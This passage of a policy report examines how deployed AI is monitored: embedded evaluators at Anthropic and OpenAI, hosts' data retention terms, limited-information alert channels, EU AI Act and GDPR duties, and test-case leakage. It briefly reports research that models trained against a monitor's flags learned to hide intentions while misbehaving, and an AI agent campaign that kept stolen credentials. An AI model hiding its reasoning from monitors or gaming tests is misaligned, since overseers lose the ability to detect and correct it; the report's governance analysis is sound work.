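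The other rule bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may prevent errors, but audits of governance depend heavily on such conversations. If an employee told Apollo that executives had ignored a warning and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, unless it found other proof.

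### Six people and billions of records

Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he welcomes METR's access but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He has seen auditors of other large systems find real problems in the areas they had time to reach but leave the rest unexamined.

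A rough calculation supports him. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching what it called billions of agent runs. If six people each read for seven hours a day and spent five minutes on every run, they would read about 126,000 in a working year, or about one in 8,000 if there were only a billion runs. They will have to rely on software to choose what they read, and much of that software will be the company's own monitoring, which is a good reason to test the monitor before anything else.

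A small team can still accomplish a lot if it can keep asking questions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

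### Who chooses the evaluators, and who edits them

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, since Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator's dependence on future access may influence its findings even when payment doesn't.

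There is some evidence of such influence. METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face breach. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

Control over publication was the main dispute in the autumn of 2026. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek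 approval over whole reports.

Redaction can keep important evidence from readers even when the evaluator controls the conclusions. Three weeks after its new access began, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

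Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme.

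His argument is reasonable for a report on how to build AI faster. It would be much less convincing for a report on how many attacks a monitor misses, since a single percentage would give rivals little help. Either way, the public has to trust METR's judgement because it can't check the evidence. METR could at least list which important evidence it was and was not able to discuss, so readers know where they are relying on that judgement.

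The dispute over OpenAI is about how much access it has given evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that on 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says the pilot doesn't meet that pledge. Transluce's description of its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's supports him. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, although it will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

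OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord requires independent assessment but, as Reuters notes, doesn't specify how to conduct it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. The criticism is a fair description of the pilot, but it's too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep its promise.

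### Are they like bank examiners?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects it, arguing that METR is too small, that it isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. On independence, Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees.

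Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and they address part of the criticism. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, and METR can object to redactions in public. The comparison with banks also has some basis, because METR's staff, like resident bank examiners, are there between formal reviews and can ask about a decision while the people who made it still remember why.

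Krell points out that Anthropic compares poorly with large banks on the number of examiners. He says these banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined procedures behind them. Rotation might also help with the social ties that worry Gyges, but few people have the skills to replace METR's team.

The most important difference is that a regulator places examiners in a bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation. METR can report a problem, but it has no legal power to make Anthropic fix it, or to stay if Anthropic withdraws the invitation. Its leverage is mostly publicity. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A public statement that METR had lost its access would probably embarrass Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public. A company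 that cared less about its reputation could choose never to invite outside examiners.

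## What must hosts and deployers provide, and what can compel them?

METR can stay at Anthropic only while Anthropic wants it there. The hospital also depends on other companies' cooperation, because its monitor needs information they hold, such as which version of the model answered a request. Which companies it needs help from depends on who runs the model.

### Who sees what in four hosting arrangements

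Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide information about deployed AI into three kinds. The first is how much customers use a model and in which industries, which hosts usually know. The second is what people use applications for, which the companies that build the applications know. The third is evidence of harm, which mostly comes from observing people and events. They want governments to link all three. For example, ten harmed patients would mean a much higher rate of harm if an AI assistant had assessed a thousand patients than if it had assessed a million.

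The table applies their analysis to four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees requests and outputs | Who sees real-world outcomes | Whose help a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer hosts its own model, as OpenAI does | The developer and the deployer | The deployer and the people affected | The developer and the deployer |
| A cloud company hosts another firm's model, as Microsoft does for Mistral | The cloud company and the deployer; the developer only if the terms allow it | The deployer and the people affected | The cloud company for records, the developer for details of the model, the deployer for outcomes |
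| A deployer runs open weights on rented servers | The deployer; the cloud company supplies the machines and has no routine need to read the requests | The deployer and the people affected | The deployer; the cloud company can confirm how much computing it used |
| A person runs open weights on private hardware | That person | That person and anyone affected | That person |

When another company hosts the model, nobody has complete records unless the companies share theirs. A hospital that ran an open-weight model itself could record nearly everything without asking anyone, but an outside auditor would then depend entirely on the hospital.

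Stein and colleagues wrote that users and application developers often expect privacy from hosts, though a host might still process their data anonymously for safety. The biggest change since 2024 came in 2026, when Anthropic made storage and monitoring a condition of using its most capable models. Companies have also begun to divide up work that a single host used to do, so knowing who hosts a model is no longer enough to know who can read the requests. For example, a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may soon store the records itself and have its own staff read the alerts, while Amazon runs monitoring software that Anthropic designed.

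### What the hospital needs from its host

The hospital can save its own copy of every request and answer. For the rest, it needs the host to cooperate in six ways:

- The host should put an exact version label on every response, not just a general name that it can point at a new model.
- It should give notice of changes early enough for the hospital to test the new version on old cases. Published promises are a weak guarantee, since OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months and gave three.
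- It should share the parts of its logs that the hospital can't record, such as changes to safety filters and which servers handled its requests.
- It should keep those logs until patients' outcomes are known.
- After an incident, it should preserve the evidence by suspending automatic deletion and, if possible, keeping the old model available so that investigators can run the case again.
- It should name a contact who can act on an incident at any hour, and the hospital should do the same.

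Thirty days of records would be enough to review the case of a patient who comes back after a week with a missed infection, but not enough for the March audit, which samples suggestions up to a year old.

The hospital's own contact details can affect whether its assistant keeps running. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, emails questions about suspected misuse to the address on the customer's account and may suspend customers who don't reply. If that address belongs to someone who left the hospital last year, the assistant could stop working before anyone there has read the question. Such a delay is plausible, since OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours.

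Hosts may also need to restrict a model quickly, and customers have to be ready. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe measures that range from blocking certain users or limiting requests to shutting the model down. They recommend that developers agree on these measures with customers in advance by contract, and define what customers will fall back on. In one of their scenarios, a company limits requests from everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. The hospital should ask whether its host has such a list and how to get on it.

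### What the main hosts keep

Hosts already store and examine many customers' requests, but mostly to find people who misuse a model, for example to plan a cyberattack. This abuse monitoring doesn't check whether the model's answers are right. If the triage assistant told every heart attack patient to wait, the host would have no misuse to flag.

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), so the host doesn't keep their requests or answers after processing them. Anthropic restricted this option on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began to require 30 days' retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue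 AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites a larger operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The new rule particularly shocked customers of Bedrock, the service through which AWS hosts other firms' models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that they could use the new models only if they let AWS send their requests and the models' answers to Anthropic, where people might review them. With every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed with AWS. Security analysts at Securosis complained that this reduced Bedrock to Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

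AWS has since stopped sharing the data. Under AWS's *Data retention* terms, AWS stores it for up to 30 days, and AWS staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. Customers who refuse these terms can't use the models. If the triage assistant ran on Fable 5 and someone in the hospital's IT department switched the account to zero retention, Bedrock would block every request.

The next table compares the main terms as of autumn 2026. They come from Anthropic's *Covered Models*, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the AWS documents and Microsoft's published terms for its Azure cloud.

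| Host and models | What the host keeps | Who may read it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable and Mythos models | All requests and answers, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Eligible customers can store the records themselves or, temporarily, have ZDR with Fable models |
| AWS: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All requests and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, if software flags them | ZDR until 31 December 2026 for customers eligible for Anthropic's new system |
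| AWS: most OpenAI models | Flagged requests and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers can ask for ZDR |
| OpenAI: customers with ZDR | Nothing, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Staff, for those images only | Customers can choose to share more |
| Microsoft: models sold by Azure | Requests and answers stored for abuse checks | Microsoft staff and automated systems | Customers with a Microsoft account team, or in certain programmes, can apply for changes |

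Google's cloud also hosts Claude, and Anthropic says that data retained there stays with Google.

The hospital may not be able to use the host's copy in an investigation. AWS warns that it may keep some of a customer's data for safety review and that the customer can't retrieve it. The hospital therefore needs its own log whatever the host stores, especially if it has ZDR.

The better terms go mainly to customers with bargaining power. Metz reports that when Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business. Less than three months later, it announced the alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had consulted more than 100 customers, and its conversations covered every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. This suggests that large customers can change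 a host's terms quickly if enough of them object. A single small hospital probably can't, and it may not be eligible for the exceptions that large customers won.

### Why hosts hold back, and some replies

Confidentiality is the most obvious objection. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A business that lets another company store such data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Anthropic responded by leaving storage and review to the customer, whose staff already have permission to read the material. But confidentiality can also limit human review, and Microsoft has warned that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without it.

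Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storing text. If each case is 20 kilobytes, the host with a million cases a day would accumulate about 600 gigabytes in 30 days, which costs roughly $14 a month to store at typical cloud prices. AI agents that work for hours produce far more text, but Metz reports that Anthropic still expects customers' storage fees to be "immaterial". Reviewers cost much more, since that host would need 17 employees to read its false alarms. Stein and colleagues add that monitoring paid for by the industry can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent monitors need funding and access.

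Hosts may also worry about liability, since a record of bad answers can become evidence in a lawsuit. O'Brien and colleagues list legal, financial and reputational risks among the reasons a developer might hesitate to restrict a model after release. Yet a host without records can't easily show that a mistake came from the hospital's instructions rather than its own model.

Stein and colleagues warn that hosts have a reason to catch less misuse if they must publish how much they catch. A regulator could reduce this incentive by planting test cases and publishing the share that each host's monitor finds.

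The security objection is stronger, because a store of medical and legal requests attracts thieves, and detailed reports of misuse can teach attackers what works. Encryption with customer-held keys reduces the risk of theft, but it doesn't help if someone steals the keys. Hosts could send sensitive reports to a regulator in confidence, but Stein and colleagues note that in other industries, full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

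They also discuss the commercial objection that figures on AI use by industry or region could show competitors where the unserved markets are. They reply that making some of this information public could increase competition, which would be good for everyone except the leading companies.

### Channels that release only a few bits

A limited-information channel partly addresses these objections. Software reads the confidential records where they are stored and releases only a small amount of information, in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

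In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, software that looks for patterns across related interactions. The records stay on servers the customer controls or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. The customer can send OpenAI more information to appeal or explain.

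Anthropic's system is similar. Its alerts contain no requests or answers, according to Help Net Security, and on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the software, so the data never leaves the cloud provider's environment. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored records, so this part of the system checks periodically, while separate filters screen every request as it arrives.

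Such an alert contains very little information. Suppose OpenAI's software had eight categories and four levels of severity. Each alert would be one of 32 possibilities, which takes 5 bits to encode (log₂ 32 = 5). A year of daily alerts would contain 1,825 bits of category and severity data, compared with about 24,000 bits for a one-page letter of 3,000 characters stored as ordinary text.

Even a one-bit answer can reveal a secret, such as whether a law firm has asked about a merger between two particular companies. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions the software may answer, as well as how long the answers may be. Someone the customer trusts should check that an update hasn't added new questions.

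A narrow signal is also hard to interpret. If the hospital's security team uses an AI model to test its own network, OpenAI might receive an alert for a severe cyberattack and could restrict the account before the hospital has explained the test. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so readers can't yet tell how much safety the companies lose by seeing less.

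The hospital could use the same idea to monitor its host. Each day, it could ask which model versions served its requests, how many requests each handled, and whether any filter or setting had changed. The answers would contain nobody else's data. To learn whether other hospitals had the same fault, an auditor could ask for totals across all hospitals, rounded to the nearest hundred to avoid exposing any individual patient.

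When counts aren't enough to answer a question, Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries of material that is too sensitive to share directly. They also propose that a few members of the audit team read some documents on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The summaries need checking because the model may leave out an important detail.

### What the EU AI Act requires

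Contracts favour whoever has more bargaining power, but a law can give a small hospital the same rights as a large bank. The EU's AI Act sets monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients.

The Act assigns most of these duties to the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it to use under its own name. If the hospital bought a finished triage assistant, the seller is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital built the assistant itself from a general-purpose model, it is probably the provider as well and has both sets of duties. The Act has no separate category for a host.

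| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply |
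| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, suspend use if the system presents a risk, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days at most, or 10 days after a death and two days after a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

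These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. It may be unclear which date applies to a triage tool that is also a medical device.

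If an assistant was already in use before the Act's starting date, the Act generally applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the host replaces the model in 2028, the hospital will have to work out whether that is a significant change.

Providers and deployers must keep logs only if they control them, which leaves a gap for hosted models. Suppose the seller of the triage assistant rents a model from a cloud company that keeps requests for 30 days. The six-month rule doesn't directly oblige the cloud company to keep them any longer. The seller and the hospital can keep their own copies of requests and answers, but the routing and filter records may exist only at the host. Article 12 doesn't close the gap either, because it sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people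 remotely by features such as their faces.

The written agreement under Article 25 could close that gap by requiring version labels, notice of changes and six months of host records. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies and protects trade secrets. It also exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, though not of general-purpose models. A provider or deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act doesn't list a supplier's refusal to sign a useful agreement among the violations that carry this fine. National penalties might cover a refusal, but the hospital's safest course is to settle the terms before it buys.

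Article 73 also protects evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A host that isn't the provider could destroy the same evidence by replacing the model on its usual schedule. The written agreement should therefore let the provider ask the host to pause the replacement or archive a copy of the model. For medical devices, the Act's incident reports cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has a separate reporting system for injuries.

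Regulators can demand the logs that a provider controls, but they may find it harder to judge whether the provider's monitoring is any good. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, sees a gap between the Act's duties and the immature methods that Rao and colleagues described, and thinks closing it will probably take harmonised standards and clearer guidance. The postponement gives standards bodies more time to write the standards, but it also means another year or more without the duties.

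### What US agencies must do

US federal agencies have had monitoring duties for longer, but those duties bind the government as a customer. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A triage assistant at a veterans' hospital would probably qualify.

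The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices. They must test a high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects, train its operators and arrange human oversight. They must also monitor it afterwards for harmful effects and for changes to the system or its setting, with periodic human review where feasible. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can grant one if compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work.

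The two approaches put pressure on different organisations. A European regulator will be able to fine the company that sells a triage assistant. OMB can't fine that company, so an agency buying the assistant has to obtain logs and notice of changes through its contract, using the threat to buy elsewhere as leverage. This could work well for a customer as large as the US government, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for keeping logs and no incident-reporting deadline comparable to the Act's 15 days. Private hospitals also don't benefit from it unless hosts extend the government's terms to all customers.

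Neither set of rules gives a government regular figures on AI use across all hosts. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with simple ones, such as use by industry, minutes of downtime, and counts of refused requests and closed accounts. They point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are more flexible, but the companies that answer may not be typical.

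### Where there is no host to compel

If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, no host can withhold logs or suddenly change the model. The hospital still has duties under EU law, because it is a deployer and perhaps also the provider. But if it loses or alters the logs, nobody else has a copy.

Outsiders can learn slightly more about a deployer that rents servers than about one that owns them. The cloud company knows who pays for the machines and how much computing they do, and it can cut off a customer that breaks its rules. But it can't confirm what the model was doing without looking inside the customer's systems, and customers pay it to keep those systems private.

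Almost none of this applies to a person who runs a model at home. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so that person has no duty to keep logs. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The original developer can publish a safer version or a warning, but it can't recall existing copies. Stein and colleagues expect that usage data would be hard to collect at scale when many small, scattered actors host the models.

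Investigators then have to look for the effects. They can search for AI-written material online, collect reports from victims and survey the people affected. Watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-made, can help if the person running the model hasn't removed them. An organisation can also watch its own systems for intruders, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face would have had the same chance of finding the July attack if the agents had run on a private computer.

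## Who owns the monitoring data, and who may use it?

Once the hospital and its host both have records of what the triage assistant did, they have to settle what each may do with them. Contracts often deal with this in a sentence about who "owns" the data. Ownership works well for a car, because only one person can drive it at a time. But copies of a patient's record can be on the hospital's server, the host's and the auditor's all at once, and nobody loses a copy when somebody else reads one. Most legal systems therefore don't treat information as property in the way they treat cars. Instead, several kinds of law give people different kinds of control over the same record:

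- A contract can set out almost any terms, but it binds only the parties that signed it. The patient didn't sign the one between the hospital and the host.
- Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A host might claim this protection for the rules in its misuse filter.
- Copyright protects original expression, so it might cover a doctor's written comments but not a blood pressure reading. US law requires a human author, which makes it doubtful that anyone holds copyright in the assistant's own words.
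- The EU's database right lets a company that invested heavily in collecting or checking data stop others from copying large parts of it. In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating the data doesn't count, which weakens a host's claim to logs that its own service generates. The United States has no such right.
- Data protection law gives rights to the person the data is about, whoever holds it. Two companies can't remove those rights by agreeing to do so.

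A clause that says "the customer owns all data" may help in a dispute, but it doesn't settle whether the host may keep a copy for 30 days, read flagged requests or count errors.

### One patient and four records

The patient who collapsed after the assistant marked him as able to wait appears in four kinds of monitoring data. The raw log contains the nurse's notes and the assistant's suggestion. A flag marks the case as possibly unsafe. In the reviewer's note, the senior doctor explains what the assistant got wrong. In the aggregate statistics, the assistant's mistake is one failure among thousands of cases.

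For each record, the parties need to agree on who may hold it, read it, use it for a new purpose, publish it and delete it. The host might hold the raw log for 30 days under a contract that bars its staff from reading it unless software flags it. The auditor might be allowed to read the log at the hospital but not to take a copy. The patient can ask for a copy but probably can't make the hospital delete its copy, since hospitals generally have to keep medical records for years. The hospital can publish its failure rate, but nobody can publish the patient's log without the patient's consent.

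The table shows what each party could reasonably claim if the hospital is in the EU and its contract lets the host use the data only to run and protect the service.

| Party | Raw log | Flag | Reviewer's note | Aggregate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A copy, and correction of errors | A copy, if it is linked to him | A copy of what concerns him | No individual claim if they are truly anonymous |
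| Hospital | To hold, read and use it for care and safety | To hold it and decide what to do | To hold it and limit who reads it | To publish them |
| Host | To hold it for a fixed period and read it in defined cases | To hold flags from its own misuse filter | None, unless the hospital shares it | To use figures about its own service |
| Developer | None, unless the contract passes it on | Details of faults in its model | A summary that helps to fix the fault | Failure rates for each version |
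| Auditor | To read a sample | To compare flags with its own verdicts | To read it after reaching its own verdict | To publish its conclusions on agreed terms |
| Regulator | To demand it under its legal powers | To demand it | To demand it, subject to any privilege | To demand them, and sometimes publish them |

Statistics are the easiest monitoring data to share, but small numbers can still expose someone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example with 100 conversations. If a report lists 70 per cent as showing low frustration and 29 per cent as medium but hides the high category, readers can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. A hospital that published its triage failures by age, sex and week could easily reveal a single patient in the same way.

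### What the GDPR settles

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller of its patients' records. The host acts as the hospital's processor when it answers a request, so it must follow the hospital's instructions and delete or return the data when the contract ends.

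If the host uses the data for its own purposes, Article 28 treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis. Training a new model for other customers would clearly be such a use. Searching requests for misuse is harder to classify, because it protects the host's reputation and other customers as well as the hospital's service.

The GDPR also limits what the hospital itself may do with the data. Under Article 5, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't use it for an incompatible one. Checking whether a triage suggestion was safe is close to the original purpose of treating the patient, while selling a dataset of the assistant's mistakes to a software company is not. For cases in between, Article 6 lists factors to weigh, such as how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. Using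 health data also requires an extra justification under Article 9. The rules are looser for research and statistics, provided safeguards are in place.

Article 15 gives the patient a right to a copy of his data, which probably includes the flag and at least part of the reviewer's note. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. A doctor's comments on a suggestion about a patient look similar, although they are partly about the software. If the host objects that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, it may have to let a regulator or court weigh that secret against the patient's right of access, as the same court held in a 2025 dispute over credit scoring.

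The right to erasure in Article 17 doesn't apply where the law requires the hospital to keep the record or where somebody needs it for a legal claim. The exception for legal claims may help a patient who has been harmed, since the log is his best evidence.

It is less clear when a log with the names removed stops being personal data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link the codes to people but not for a recipient with no realistic way to do so. The same file could therefore be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the auditor. But a nurse's note about a 91-year-old with a rare disease who arrived on Christmas night may identify him even without a name. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, as Anthropic summarises them, set three tests for anonymous data, which few raw triage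 logs would pass: no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to information held elsewhere, and the data supports no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

### What the Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products such as cars and patient monitors the right to access the data those products generate and to have it sent to another company. The triage assistant, which answers typed questions from a server, isn't a connected product. If it came built into a bedside monitor, the hospital could ask for the readings but perhaps not the suggestions, because the Act excludes information that a company infers from the readings through further investment. The user is whoever owns or rents the product, so these rights would belong to the hospital, not the patient.

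Another part of the Act lets customers who leave a cloud provider take their inputs, outputs and related metadata with them, but not the provider's trade secrets. A hosted model probably counts as a cloud service here. However, the right may not cover the host's routing and filter records, which the host is most likely to claim as its own.

If the two laws conflict, the GDPR prevails. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to both, including a change to the definition of personal data.

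### May data collected for safety train a model?

A host can give good reasons for reusing monitoring data. If the assistant missed a heart attack, the case could help engineers fix the fault and test the repair. It could also help them improve the filter that should have caught the error, and train the next model, which the host would sell widely. Fixing the fault is close to the reason the hospital shared the case. Training the next model mainly benefits the host, and the patient would hardly expect it.

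Hosts' terms differ mostly by type of customer. The table gives the positions that two leading hosts, OpenAI and Anthropic, described in 2025. OpenAI's come from *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Anthropic's come from two accounts of its August 2025 policy change: *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training* (Constantinescu, 2025) and Plushcap's (2025) summary of the company's announcement.

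| Host | Consumers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users choose in their settings whether chats help to improve ChatGPT | No training on their data by default |
| Anthropic | Users choose whether chats train models; if they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years | Outside the new consumer policy |

A nurse who pastes a patient's notes into her own ChatGPT or Claude account therefore puts them under different terms from those the hospital negotiated, and the hospital may never find out.

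Anthropic's change also shows that a company can revise such terms. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a company paper from December 2024, stated that Anthropic did not train its generative models on user conversations by default. Eight months later, Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to do so. According to Plushcap, the data would train new models and also improve the classifiers that detect harmful use, so the new policy covered both product development and safety. A hospital that wants to allow only one of these uses needs a contract that separates them.

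There is also a technical reason for the separation. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor flagged, the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. Using a monitor's flags in training may therefore make the model look safer while making the monitor less able to detect misbehavior.

Deletion is also harder after training. The host can erase the patient's log, but that doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said in an opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case whether a given model is.

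A fair contract might let the host use a flagged case to fix the fault, test the fix and then delete the case after a set period. The host would need separate permission to train a model on the case.

### The auditor's test questions

Auditors also need to keep their test cases secret. Suppose the hospital's auditor writes 60 cases of early infection with nearly normal readings and sends them to the live model. The host now has the cases in its logs. If it trains on them, the next version may do well on those 60 cases and still miss early infections in real patients. Even without training, an engineer who read the cases could adjust a filter to recognise them.

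The GDPR doesn't help here, because the patients are invented. The auditor probably holds copyright in the wording of the cases, but not in the idea of testing for early infections. Whether copyright stops a developer from training on a text is also disputed. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* points to two US rulings from June 2025 that found training to be fair use, which needs no permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, publishers were still waiting for a ruling in the New York Times case against OpenAI.

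A negotiated contract is much safer than the host's standard terms because it can bar the host from training on test material, limit who reads that material and set a date for deleting it. Auditors who test a model without the host's knowledge can't negotiate one, so they depend on the standard terms. A business account would give them more protection than a consumer account.

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, shows why these terms should be in writing and public. OpenAI commissioned it from the research organisation Epoch AI. In January 2025, after OpenAI announced a strong result on it, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. An Epoch researcher said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch also withheld a set of problems from OpenAI,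 which was better protection than the verbal agreement.

Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. The hospital's auditor can do this most simply by writing new cases for every audit and treating the old ones as public. The auditor can also compare the model's scores on old and new cases. If the model gets 95 per cent right on last year's cases and 70 per cent on new ones of the same difficulty, the old cases have probably leaked.

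### How ChatGPT logs reached the New York Times

A court can override both a contract and a privacy policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and a federal court in New York is now handling the lawsuit together with 15 others. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT produced for its users, which was recorded in OpenAI's logs.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered consumers, small teams and API customers, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers. In June, Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete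 chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this followed an agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still kept the chats it had already stored from April to September, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If a user elsewhere had deleted a chat in May, OpenAI could therefore still have it long after the promised 30 days.

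The logs that the publishers obtained were consumer conversations from a different period, December 2022 to November 2024. They excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Then, in October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works.

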